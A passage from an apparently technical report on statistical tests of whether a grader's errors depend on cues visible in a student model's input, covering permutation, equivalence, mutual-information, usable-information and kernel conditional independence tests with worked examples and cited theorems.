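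The false-alarm guarantee holds for any measure of association the developer chooses, but the test's power depends on the choice. If the whole argument is independent of the polish given Y, then so is every feature of the argument, such as its topic. Rejecting independence for the topic therefore also rejects it for the whole argument. Failing to reject it for the topic leaves open whether the argument's length, vocabulary or structure is associated with the polish given Y.

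The submissions must also be separate draws. If ten authors each write 100 submissions, and each has one favourite topic and one style, topic and polish will probably look related in the sample even if authors' topics and styles are unrelated in general. Taking one submission per author avoids this.

### Labels that are only nearly right

The supervisor gets Y wrong, so the developer needs a better source of labels for the test. Labels that are good but imperfect can cause false alarms.

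Let Y be a fair coin flip. X matches Y 90% of the time and S matches it 80% of the time, independently of each other given Y, so the null hypothesis is true. The developer does not have Y and instead groups the examples by a stand-in label that matches Y 90% of the time, independently of X and S given Y. Among examples with stand-in label 1, Y is still 0 in 10% of cases, and X helps identify them. In this group, S is 1 in 79% of cases when X is 1, but in only 50% when X is 0. Within each group, X and S have a correlation of about 0.26, so a test on 1,000 examples almost surely raises a false alarm.

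The same calculation for more accurate stand-in labels gives these approximate results for a test at the 5% level:

| Accuracy of the stand-in label | Correlation of X and S within groups | False alarms with 1,000 examples | False alarms with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.26 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 0.16 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 24% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.004 | 5% | 7% |

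More data makes the problem worse, because the test becomes able to detect the small correlation that the label errors create.

Grouping submissions by the grader's own marks does not solve the problem either. The grader from the first section errs on 80% of submissions with misleading prose and on no others. The invalid arguments that this grader passes are all fluent, because only fluent prose misleads the grader into passing them. Of the valid arguments that pass, 6% are clumsy. Among passed submissions, a bare argument that reveals its validity therefore helps to predict the prose, although it does not help among submissions with the same true validity.

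The test needs far fewer trusted labels than training does. About 800 give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 within classes. They might come from a panel of logicians or, for programming tasks, from thorough test suites. A second panel can estimate how often the first one errs, though it will miss errors that both panels make. The trusted sample also has to resemble the rest of the data. If the logicians agree only on the easy arguments, the test doesn't cover the hard ones, where the prose probably influences the grader most.

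### Holding more fixed than the label

X and S may be dependent given Y, for example if difficult arguments tend to be written in clumsier prose, since the bare argument shows how difficult it is. They may still be independent given both Y and the difficulty. If the grader's mark depends only on the truth, the difficulty, the prose and unrelated randomness, the derivation in the first section then gives one error rate for each class and level of difficulty. As with the grader who erred more often on long arguments, differences between levels do no harm if the rate at each level is the same in both classes and below one half.

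With five levels of difficulty and two classes, 1,000 submissions fall into ten groups of about 100, and the permutation test works as before. If the developer also holds topic fixed, and there are twenty topics, the groups shrink to about five submissions each.

Holding more variables fixed can also make the test pointless. If Z contains the student's whole input, X cannot vary once Z is known, so independence holds trivially even when the input reveals every cue. The developer should add a variable to Z only if the student can safely learn how the error rate varies with it.

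As in the previous section, let Z be the full text of an argument, X a reader's notes on it, and S the polish of the original prose. Texts are discrete, but nearly every text occurs only once, so nearly every group of examples with the same Z has one member. Such groups cannot be shuffled, so the permutation test never rejects.

No other test does much better if it has to be valid for every null distribution with a discrete Z. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that the power of such a test against any alternative is at most

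αρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J,

where J is any whole number that is at least n(n − 1), and ρ is the probability that J draws of Z are all different. Suppose the developer has 1,000 texts, and that even 100 million texts from the same source would contain no repeats with 99% probability. A test at the 5% level then has at most 7% power. If Z has equally many chances of taking each of its values, power vanishes when the number of values grows much faster than n⁴.

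The proof starts with a list of J examples drawn from the alternative and assumes that no two share a value of Z. We treat this list as a population and draw n examples from it at random with replacement. In this population, each Z determines its X and S, so X and S are independent given Z, and a valid test rejects with probability at most α. But if J is much larger than n², the same example is unlikely to be drawn twice. The n examples then look like a fresh sample from the alternative, so the test rarely rejects on samples from the alternative either.

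### How many examples the groups need

The required sample grows as the number of groups rises from ten towards one per text. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, work out how quickly it grows for discrete variables. Conditional mutual information measures how much X reveals about S once Z is known, and it is zero only if X and S are independent given Z. The task is to tell whether it is zero or at least ε, and be right at least two thirds of the time.

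If X, S and Z each take d values and ε is fixed, about d^(7/4) examples are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning the whole distribution would take about d³. For d = 100, that is roughly 3,000 examples for the test and a million for learning the distribution. Canonne and colleagues proved that no test can improve on the exponent 7/4.

For a yes-no X and a yes-no S, with d values of Z, the requirement is the smaller of

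d^(7/8)/ε and d^(6/7)/ε^(8/7),

again up to constants and logarithms, and the lower bound of Seyfried and colleagues matches it. A correlation of 0.1 within groups corresponds to an ε of about 0.005. At that value, going from 10 groups to 1,000 multiplies the number of examples needed by about 56. The constants are unknown, so the formula gives this ratio but no actual sample size.

The required sample size grows more slowly than the number of groups because the test can pool evidence from all the values of Z that repeat. When two examples share a value of Z, the test can combine X from one with S from the other. These artificial examples follow the distribution that the data would have if X and S were independent given Z, and the test compares them with real ones. But a value that is half as common produces a quarter as many pairs, so rare values are underrepresented, and correcting for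 this takes more data.

When X takes far more values than S and Z, the requirement also grows at least as fast as the two-thirds power of the number of possible inputs. A whole argument has too many possible values for such a guarantee to be useful, so in practice the guarantee covers a coarse summary of the student's input, such as its topic and length.

### Binning a continuous variable

When values of Z do not repeat, a test has to treat similar values as equal. Suppose Z is a difficulty score between 0 and 1, averaged over many judges. Neykov and colleagues make a smoothness assumption that, for some constant L, the distributions of X at scores z and z′ differ in total variation by at most L|z − z′|, and likewise for S. If L is 2, changing the score by 0.01 changes the probability of polished prose by at most two percentage points.

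Smoothness is needed because binning similar scores can itself create dependence. Suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the notes mention a mistake with probability equal to the score, and the prose is clumsy with the same probability. Suppose also that the two are independent given the exact score. If one bin covers all scores, their correlation is 0.33, because both become more likely as the score rises. With ten equal-width bins, the correlation is below 0.02 in every bin. Halving a bin's width cuts the covariance within it to a quarter.

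Given n examples, Neykov and colleagues' test for discrete X and S divides the range of Z into about n^(2/5) bins, which is 16 bins for 1,000 examples and 100 for 100,000. In each bin with at least four examples, it estimates the squared distance between the joint distribution of X and S and the product of their separate distributions. It then adds these estimates, weighting each by the number of examples in its bin, and rejects if the total exceeds a constant times n^(1/5).

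They prove that this test reliably detects dependence if the joint distribution of X and S also changes smoothly with Z and the true distribution's total variation distance from every conditionally independent one is at least a constant times n^(−2/5). They also prove that no test can achieve a better rate. Detecting dependence at half the distance therefore takes about 5.7 times as many examples. When X and S are continuous too, the rate is n^(−2s/(5s+2)), where s describes how smooth their joint density is. For s = 1, halving the distance takes about 11 times as many examples.

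These results are favourable for a single score, but the theorem does not specify the constant in the rejection threshold. That constant depends on L, which the developer does not know. In their simulations, Neykov and colleagues set the threshold by shuffling within bins.

### Shuffling within bins

This is the local permutation test, and Kim and colleagues worked out when it is valid. It follows the procedure for a discrete Z, with bins in place of classes. Under the smoothness assumption above, its false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a constant times L·h·√n, where h is the width of the widest bin and n is the sample size. The bound grows with n because the slight dependence that binning creates is easier to detect in a larger sample. With 10,000 examples, the bins have to be much narrower than 1/100 for the bound to be useful.

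Narrow bins contain few examples, which reduces the test's power. The n^(2/5) bins that give the best rate are too wide for this bound to control false alarms. Under a stronger smoothness condition, the excess is at most proportional to L²h²√n, and n^(2/5) bins are narrow enough. Kim and colleagues also suggest computing the measure of association in wide bins but shuffling only within narrower bins inside them. This keeps the best rate of power while controlling false alarms for less smooth distributions.

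Their bounds cannot be improved in general. When the bins are too wide, some smooth null distributions push the false-alarm rate close to 100%. In the example that proves this, nearly all values of Z fall into one bin, which suggests choosing the bins after looking at Z. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), also in a paper called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, analyse tests that do so. The developer may look at the values of Z, but not at X or S, and can form groups as small as pairs of neighbours. The false-alarm rate is then at most α plus

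4 Σₖ (mₖ − 1) · Δₖ(X) · Δₖ(S),

where mₖ is the number of examples in group k, and Δₖ(X) is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of X at any two values of Z in the group. Δₖ(S) is the same for S.

Because the distances are multiplied, only one of them has to be small. If the prose is equally likely to be polished at every level of difficulty, the excess is zero however abruptly the notes change with difficulty. This is one reason for randomising the cues. Otherwise, the distances must be very small for the bound to be useful. For 500 pairs in which both distances are 0.01, the bound allows an excess of 0.2, so a test at the 5% level might give false alarms up to 25% of the time. For measures that add up contributions from many groups of similar weight, Chen and colleagues prove another bound that allows wider bins as the sample grows.

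Using small groups reduces the test's power only a little. In a model with normally distributed noise and weak dependence, a test that uses groups of m examples has √((m − 1)/m) times the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test, which knows all the distributions involved. This is 71% for pairs and 89% for groups of five. Pairs therefore need about twice as many examples as the best possible test, so larger groups can reduce the sample by at most half, and they increase the risk of false alarms.

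### Whether anyone can check smoothness

Smoothness is plausible for a difficulty score, but ordinary data collection can break it. Suppose one panel of judges handles law and records scores to one decimal place, while another handles plumbing and records them to three. The topic can then be inferred from the score's last digits. If lawyers also write more polished prose, both the notes and the prose can change abruptly between scores of 0.500 and 0.501. A developer who knows how the scores were produced can look for such problems.

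The data alone cannot rule out the null distributions on which the local permutation test gives too many false alarms. Suppose some check could reliably flag all of them while usually passing smooth distributions. The developer could then reject independence only when the data pass the check and the permutation test rejects. This combined test would be valid for every null distribution and still have power against smooth alternatives, which contradicts the impossibility theorem. Chen and colleagues show that when Z is a single number and X and S have densities given Z, the average product of the two distances between neighbouring values always shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It can shrink arbitrarily slowly, so smoothness is an assumption about how fast it does.

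For whole texts, the assumption is much less plausible. Inserting the word "not" can make a valid argument invalid, which changes both what the notes are likely to say and how likely the prose is to be polished. Texts that differ by one word may therefore be poor matches for shuffling. One could measure similarity by embeddings instead, but close neighbours are rare when there are many coordinates. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over ten coordinates, a cube that contains one point on average has sides about half as long as each coordinate's range.

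A developer who can collect new data can avoid the smoothness assumption by having each bare argument written up twice. Two randomly chosen people write it up in their own prose, and a different reader takes notes from each version. The text of the bare argument is exactly the same within each pair, so swapping the records of polish within pairs gives a valid permutation test. Only pairs with one polished and one clumsy version are informative, and the test measures whether the notes tend to reveal which version is polished.

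## Why a test that finds nothing does not certify independence

If a valid test does not reject independence, the student's input may still reveal the cues. Validity only limits how often the test rejects independence when it holds, and a test with little power rarely rejects it even when it is false. With 250 valid arguments on each topic, the permutation test almost always detected that 70% of the law arguments but only 50% of the plumbing arguments were polished. With 25 on each topic, it missed this difference more than three times in four.

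*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing that there is no effect. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, a high p-value cannot show that the null hypothesis is likely.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

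A certificate has to limit the risk of false reassurance, where the developer declares X and S close to independent given Z when they are not. The developer can do this by making the null hypothesis that the dependence exceeds some tolerance δ, and issuing a certificate only if the data reject it. The level of the test then limits the rate of false reassurance. The tolerance has to be above zero because no finite sample can distinguish exact independence from a very small dependence.

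Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Halsey gives the example of an imaginary study of whether red deer have different heart rates when walking and rutting, where a difference below 10 beats per minute would not matter. The researcher runs two one-sided tests. If they reject both a difference above 10 (p = 0.003) and a difference below −10 (p = 0.01), the true difference is probably too small to matter. If the second test instead gives p = 0.437, the data are inconclusive, even though an ordinary test finds no significant difference.

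The same method works for the grader. Suppose the developer can tolerate a difference of up to ten percentage points between the shares of law and plumbing arguments that are polished. If both shares are 60% in samples of 250 each, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to 7 points. This is within the tolerance, so the developer can issue a certificate with a 5% risk of false reassurance. If the shares are 62% and 58%, the interval runs from −3 to 11 points, which exceeds the tolerance, so the developer needs more data before certifying anything. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case.

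This certificate covers only topic and polish, but when all the variables have few possible values, the developer can certify their whole joint distribution. The test by Seyfried and colleagues controls both kinds of error, so a verdict of "independent" certifies that the conditional mutual information is below ε. Repeating the test on fresh data and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. But the required sample grows without limit as the number of possible inputs rises, so no sample size is large enough for every possible X.

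### Two numbers that share a digit

Let X and S be random numbers between 0 and 1 that are independent except that their thirtieth decimal digits always agree. Anyone who knows X then knows one digit of S, which has ten equally likely values. The mutual information between X and S is therefore log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. But a test that does not use the thirtieth digit rejects independence no more often than it would if X and S were fully independent, because all the other digits are independent.

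This example has no conditioning variable, so Shah and Peters's theorem does not apply, and a developer can validly test for dependence. But the developer still cannot certify independence.

The earlier coin-toss argument, with stripes in the range of X instead of Z, proves this for every possible procedure. Let S be a yes-no cue for whether the prose is polished. The range of X is divided into a trillion equal stripes, and a coin toss for each stripe decides whether the prose is polished when X falls in it. After the tosses, X completely determines S, and their mutual information is almost certainly very close to one bit, the maximum for a yes-no cue.

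With 10,000 examples, the probability that any two share a stripe is about 0.005%. If no two do, the data look just as they would if the polish had nothing to do with X. Suppose a procedure gives false reassurance at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the dependence exceeds half a bit. Averaged over the coin tosses, it then issues a certificate at most 5% of the time. When X and S are independent, it can therefore issue one at most 5.005% of the time. Finer stripes bring this limit arbitrarily close to 5%, so the procedure certifies true independence no more often than one that ignores the data and issues certificates at random 5% of the time.

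Whole texts cause the same problem because they rarely repeat. If 10,000 bare arguments are all different, then for any pattern of polished and clumsy prose, some rule could determine the polish from the argument. Only an assumption about the source of the texts can exclude such a rule.

The hidden pattern can also be much coarser than a thirtieth digit. *BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) considers points that lie on a grid of X-shaped crosses. Each coordinate is evenly spread from 0 to 1, but knowing one leaves only a few possible values for the other. With 64 crosses and 20,000 points, the pattern is plainly visible in a scatterplot, yet many standard tests have no power to detect it. Zhang proves that every test meeting a mild condition on its rejection region fails to detect some strong dependence. For any sample size, any such test with level α, and any ε > 0, there is a distribution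 far from independence in total variation under which the test rejects independence with probability at most α + ε.

Zhang's remedy is to fix a resolution in advance. Keeping only the first few binary digits of each variable turns the data into a table with finitely many cells, and a suitable test can detect every kind of dependence in that table. The developer could then certify near-independence at that resolution, but not at finer ones. The number of cells grows quickly with the resolution, reaching about a million at ten binary digits per variable.

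### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Other statistical quantities permit conclusions in only one direction. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, discusses the number of modes, or peaks, of an unknown density. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three modes, but generally cannot say that it has at most three. This is because a tiny change to a distribution can add a peak too narrow to notice, whereas removing a prominent peak takes a large change. Donoho's procedure forms a 95% confidence region from all the distributions close enough to the data, and reports the smallest number of modes among them. Reporting the largest would be useless because it has no limit.

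The same reasoning applies to mutual information. Overwriting the thirtieth digit of S with that of X changes S by less than 10⁻²⁹ but raises the mutual information by 3.3 bits. The data may therefore show that X reveals at least 0.2 bits about S, but without further assumptions they cannot show that X reveals at most 0.2 bits.

The impossibility depends on requiring a stated confidence at a given sample size. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) instead require only that a rule make finitely many errors as the sample grows, and they show that such a rule can decide whether a density has a single mode. But nobody can tell from the data whether the rule has made its last error, so it cannot provide a certificate to a developer with one data set.

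The sample size limits even lower bounds on mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) considers any procedure that computes such a bound from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. It proves that, for N of at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, whatever the true distribution. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) With a million samples, this is about 33 nats. Proving that two variables share 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

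The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, or unpredictability, of either variable. McAllester and Stratos keep the kN² most common outcomes of a distribution, for a constant k, and replace the rarer ones with kN² equally likely outcomes. N samples from either distribution will probably contain no rare outcome twice, so a procedure that counts repeated outcomes cannot tell the two distributions apart. But the new distribution has only 2kN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). A valid lower bound for the new distribution cannot exceed this value, so it will usually not exceed it for the original distribution either.

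This theorem limits how much dependence anyone can prove, and does not address proofs that dependence is small. It hardly matters for a yes-no cue, which carries at most one bit of information. The coin-toss argument rules out a certificate of independence even for such a cue.

### What a certificate would buy

Suppose the developer obtains a certificate anyway, perhaps because the variables have few values or because smoothness is a reasonable assumption. Let it establish that the conditional mutual information between the label W and the input X given Y is at most δ nats. This quantity compares the label's distribution p given the input and the class with its distribution q given the class alone. It is the average, over inputs and classes, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

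KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)).

Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between p and q is at most √(KL/2). For a yes-no label, this distance is simply the change in the probability of an error. Because the square root is a concave function, the average of √(KL/2) is at most the square root of the average KL divided by 2. Therefore

average of |P(W ≠ Y | X, Y) − P(W ≠ Y | Y)| ≤ √(δ/2).

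With δ = 0.02, knowing the input changes the probability of an error by at most 0.1 on average. If the mark depends only on the truth, the cues and unrelated randomness, a certificate for the cues gives the same guarantee, because X then reveals no more about W than about S.

If half the valid arguments are about law and half about plumbing, and 70% of the law arguments and 50% of the plumbing arguments are polished, then topic and polish share 0.021 nats of mutual information among valid arguments. Knowing the topic changes the probability of polish by 0.1, close to the limit of 0.102 given by Pinsker's inequality. So even a tolerance as small as 0.02 nats only just excludes a difference of 20 percentage points between two equally common topics.

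The average can also be small when the effect on rare inputs is large. Suppose maritime law makes up 1% of submissions in each class, and the grader errs on 90% of those arguments but on 20% of all others. The conditional mutual information is about 0.011 nats, well within the tolerance, and the average change in the error rate is 1.4 percentage points. But a student that learns to predict the marks will get every maritime argument wrong, because most marks on these arguments are wrong. If a shipping company later uses the student, most of its questions may be about maritime law.

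The certificate does limit how common such inputs can be. In a class where the average error rate is 20%, an input with an error rate of one half has a divergence of

½ ln(0.5/0.2) + ½ ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223 nats,

and higher error rates have larger divergences. If both classes have this average error rate and the overall average divergence is at most 0.02, at most 9% of inputs can have an error rate of one half or more. Reducing 9% to 0.1% requires a tolerance of about 0.0002 nats. By the formulas of Seyfried and colleagues, the stricter tolerance takes at least 90 times as many examples.

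### Dependence that the student cannot compute

Mutual information can also be too strict a measure. Suppose every stripped submission keeps a reference number that the submission system made by encrypting a rating of the original prose together with some random digits. The input then completely determines the cue, because anyone with the key can decrypt the number. But if the encryption is secure, a student without the key cannot use the number to predict the grader's errors, so those errors still act as noise.

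Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure information relative to a family of predictors, V. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of S. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual value. The usable information from X to S is

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | X),

where H_V(S) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve without the input, and H_V(S | X) is the lowest with it. The family has to allow its predictors to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. For the independence condition in this report's sense, the predictors should know Y in both cases. The resulting difference, H_V(S | Y) − H_V(S | X, Y), is the conditional version that *Data Checklist* (2024) describes for removing the influence of a chosen attribute.

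If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normal noise of a fixed size, it equals the variance in S that a linear regression explains. For the encrypted rating, usable information is close to zero under any practical family of predictors that lacks the key.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information between the message and its subject, but it makes the subject much easier to predict. Encryption is an extreme case, but *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can also contain a lot of information about a variable in a form too nonlinear for a simple predictor to use.

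The supervisor also processes data, so low usable information about the cues does not guarantee low usable information about the labels. Suppose the original prose contains a coded message, the grader has the key and marks according to the message, and the bare argument contains the message in plain words. A student without the key cannot predict the code but can easily predict the marks. The developer should therefore also measure how well V predicts W given Y.

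The advantage of usable information is that the developer can bound it from above. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, an estimate from n examples is off by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/η)/n)

with probability at least 1 − 2η. R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random noise in a sample of that size. This does not contradict the coin-toss argument. A family with low complexity cannot memorise a trillion tosses, so dependence of that kind does not count as usable.

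The guarantee requires many examples, however. Suppose all the predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, which makes B about 2.3. Reducing the second term to 0.01 nats at 95% confidence then takes about 1.6 million examples, and the bound also includes R. The conditional version needs trusted values of Y for all of these examples. Sharper bounds might reduce the number, but a large neural network can often fit any labels in its training sample. In that case R does not shrink, and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

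The estimate also assumes that the developer has found the best predictor in V for the sample. If training stops at a worse one, the loss with the input is too high, and the developer underestimates the usable information. An average over examples can again hide rare ones. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of the measure, which gives the reduction in loss for each example. The developer can look for large values, but this only helps with the kinds of input in the sample.

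### When a stronger student comes later

A certificate relative to today's student can justify using that student. If V contains every model that training could produce, the trained student cannot predict the grader's errors better than the certificate allows, as long as it receives the same kind of inputs.

However, the developer may later train a stronger student on the same labels. If V already allows every constant prediction of a yes-no cue, enlarging V cannot reduce the usable information, because the larger family cannot do better without the input but may do better with it. The old certificate does not limit how large the increase can be. In the encryption example, a family that contains the key raises the usable information from nearly zero to everything the rating reveals.

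Well-designed encryption leaves a wide margin between what today's methods can compute and what it would take to break it, but no such margin protects traces of style in a bare argument. A stronger model may be able to infer the writer's prose from the order of the premises or the choice of technical terms, and there is no reason to expect one model generation to extract everything that the next one can. The certificate should therefore expire when a stronger student trains on the labels. If the developer has kept the trusted sample, repeating the measurement with a new model family mostly takes computing time.

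Using the student's own architecture as V avoids some of the difficulty, but the student may train on far more data than the developer has for the audit. A model that learns nothing about the cue from 1,000 trusted examples might learn to recognise it from a million marks. The complexity term R accounts for this possibility, which is one reason a guarantee is much harder to obtain than a low estimate. A family with more capacity than the current student gives some extra protection but makes R larger.

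### Counting leaks one at a time

Some leaks are recognisable in a single example. A stripped argument might still contain a sentence of the original prose or the writer's name. The developer can have people check a random sample of inputs and count these leaks.

If a share p of all inputs contains a recognisable leak, the probability of finding none in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this probability is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so finding no leak gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. The general limit, which statisticians call the rule of three, is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the checkers find one leak, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 inputs.

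This upper bound needs no assumption about smoothness or predictors, because the developer is estimating the rate of one yes-no event. But it covers only leaks that the checkers recognise. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, applies the rule to trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and advises asking how thorough the search for side effects was. If checkers recognise half of all leaks, the limit on the total rate doubles to 0.2%. The developer can estimate the checkers' detection rate by planting known leaks among the inputs, but the estimate may not hold for other kinds of leak.

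The rule also does not cover dependence that appears only across many examples. Someone who reads 3,000 arguments about law and plumbing may find no trace of the original prose in any of them, even if 70% of the law arguments and 50% of the plumbing arguments are polished.

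## Kernel tests and how often they raise false alarms

Shuffling within groups works when values of Z repeat or nearly repeat. They rarely do when Z is a text embedding, so a developer can use regression instead. The developer predicts the cue and the student's input separately from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors, or residuals, are related. Kernel tests do this for a very large family of functions of S and X at once.

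### Residuals of functions

If S, X and Z are jointly normal, S and X are independent given Z exactly when the residuals from linear regressions of S on Z and of X on Z are uncorrelated. For other distributions, S and X can be dependent given Z even when these residuals are uncorrelated. Suppose that, whatever Z is, S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and X = S². The residuals are uncorrelated, yet one can tell from X whether S is zero. If one squares S before computing its residuals, they are correlated with those of X.

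In 1980 the statistician J. J. Daudin characterised conditional independence by residuals of functions. In the form that He and colleagues give, S and X are independent given Z if and only if

E[ w(Z) · (f(S) − E[f(S) | Z]) · (g(X) − E[g(X) | Z]) ] = 0

for all functions f, g and w with a finite mean square. If independence holds, the two residuals are independent at each value of Z and each averages zero, so their product does too. For the converse, let f and g indicate whether S and X fall in some chosen sets, and let w indicate whether Z falls in some region. If the average is zero for every such choice, the joint probabilities of S and X given Z are the products of the separate ones, which is the definition of conditional independence.

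The weight w matters because S and X may be positively related at some values of Z and negatively at others. These relationships can cancel in an unweighted average over Z, but not in an average restricted to values of Z where the relationship has the same sign.

### Kernels and conditional mean embeddings

Nobody can check infinitely many functions one by one, but a kernel makes it possible to check them together. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and equals the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′). The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

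k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the lengthscale. With ℓ = 1, identical numbers have a similarity of 1, numbers one apart have 0.61, and numbers three apart have 0.01. The feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but the calculations need only their inner products, which the kernel supplies. Combinations of these features can approximate any function with a finite mean square, so checking the features is enough.

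The residual of a feature vector φ(S) is φ(S) − E[φ(S) | Z], where E[φ(S) | Z] is the conditional mean embedding of S given Z. If S is 1 for polished prose and 0 otherwise, and its only feature is S itself, the embedding is the probability of polished prose given Z. With a Gaussian kernel, the embedding determines the whole distribution of S given Z.

The developer has to estimate these embeddings, usually by kernel ridge regression on a separate training sample of m examples. The estimate at z is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, with weights

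(K + λmI)⁻¹ k(z).

Here K contains the similarities between the training values of Z, k(z) contains their similarities to z, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the regression smooths.

### The test statistic

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, turned Daudin's result into the kernel conditional independence test, or KCI. In its current form, the statistic multiplies the entries of three kernel matrices and averages over all pairs of n test examples:

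KCI = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) · ⟨rᵢ, rⱼ⟩ · ⟨qᵢ, qⱼ⟩, summed over i ≠ j,

where rᵢ is the residual feature vector of S for example i, and qᵢ is that of X.

If the residuals are ordinary numbers, each term becomes k(zᵢ, zⱼ) · (rᵢqᵢ) · (rⱼqⱼ). Under independence, the product rᵢqᵢ averages zero at every value of Z, and so does the statistic. If the two residuals tend to have the same sign in some region of Z, or tend to have opposite signs there, the products rᵢqᵢ and rⱼqⱼ tend to share a sign, so pairs of examples from that region contribute mostly positive terms. The statistic can therefore detect a relationship that changes direction with Z.

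According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), the computing time of kernel tests typically grows with the cube of the sample size, so a test on twice as many samples takes eight times as long. Two faster versions, RCIT and RCoT, approximate the kernels with random features.

The developer also needs a threshold for the statistic. With exact embeddings and a true null hypothesis, n times the statistic approaches a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, each minus its average of 1. Zhang and colleagues claimed the same for estimated embeddings, but their proof has the gap mentioned earlier. They estimate the weights from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrices, then either simulate the sum or, more quickly, approximate it with a gamma distribution. The wild bootstrap, which Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024) use in *Practical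 Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, gives every example a random sign and multiplies each pair's term by the signs of its two examples. This breaks up any systematic agreement between pairs but keeps the terms the same size. The statistic is recalculated this way many times, and the p-value is the share of recalculated values that exceed the real one.

With each method, the threshold is roughly a constant divided by n. None of them allows for errors in the estimated embeddings.

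### How regression errors imitate dependence

As mentioned earlier, a simple kernel test is valid at every sample size if the embeddings are exact. For kernels with values of at most 1, He and colleagues prove this for a test that rejects when KCI exceeds

32 √(ln(1/α) / (n − 1)).

This threshold is very cautious. At the 5% level it is still 0.18 with 100,000 examples, far above a constant divided by n.

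The earlier example of the careful reader's notes shows what goes wrong when the embeddings must be estimated. Z is again the full text of a bare argument, and S is whether the original prose was polished. X is now whether the notes mention a mistake. Suppose valid and invalid arguments are equally common, 60% of valid and 30% of invalid ones were polished, and the notes mention a mistake for 20% of valid and 80% of invalid ones. Validity is still the only link between S and X, so they are independent given Z.

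Now suppose neither regression can extract validity from the text, so for every text one predicts a 45% chance of polish and the other a 50% chance of a mistake. For valid arguments, the polish residual averages +0.15 and the mistake residual averages −0.30. For invalid arguments, the averages are −0.15 and +0.30. The product of the residuals therefore averages −0.045 in both classes instead of zero.

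If every pair has the same weight, the statistic averages 0.045², or about 0.002. With n test examples, the 5% threshold is about 0.18/n. With 100 examples, the threshold is 0.0018, and the test gives a false alarm about 44% of the time. With 1,000, it is 0.00018, and the test gives a false alarm almost every time. Even if better regressions halve both errors, about 41% of tests with 1,000 examples still give false alarms.

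The general formula for ordinary numerical residuals under the null hypothesis is

E[KCI] = E[ k(Z, Z′) · Δ_S(Z) Δ_S(Z′) · Δ_X(Z) Δ_X(Z′) ],

where Z′ is a second independent draw of Z, and Δ_S and Δ_X are the errors of the two regressions. Regression errors tend to change smoothly with Z, so they usually have the same sign at similar values, which makes the average positive. Training the two regressions on separate samples does not prevent this. In the example, both would miss validity whichever texts they learned from.

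He and colleagues show that standard thresholds are reliable only if this bias shrinks faster than 1/n. Pogodin and colleagues report that the error of an estimated embedding shrinks at best like m^(−1/4) when the feature space is as rich as the Gaussian kernel's. The bias contains the square of each regression's error, so it shrinks at best like 1/m. The training sample therefore has to grow faster than the test sample, and a developer who uses every new example for testing makes false alarms more likely.

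An experiment with photographs shows how much the regression matters on real data. Yi Zhang and colleagues wrote code that tests whether a photograph of a face helps to predict the person's age, given the same photograph with one region masked. With a network pretrained on a large image collection, the p-values stayed above 5%, which suggests that the masked regions added little. The code was later rerun by He and colleagues, who trained the same network from scratch. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region even though the photographs were the same, so the change came from the regression.

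### Choosing the kernel on Z

A developer can reduce misses by choosing a better kernel for Z, but this can increase false alarms. In a simulation by He and colleagues, Z is standard normal and

S = cos(Z) + 0.1 r, X = exp(Z) + 0.1 q,

where r and q are standard normal noise. Under the null hypothesis they are independent. Under the alternative, their correlation is sin(βZ), which is positive at some values of Z and negative at others, and averages zero. The generalised covariance measure, which is nearly a special case of KCI with an infinite lengthscale on Z, cannot detect this dependence.

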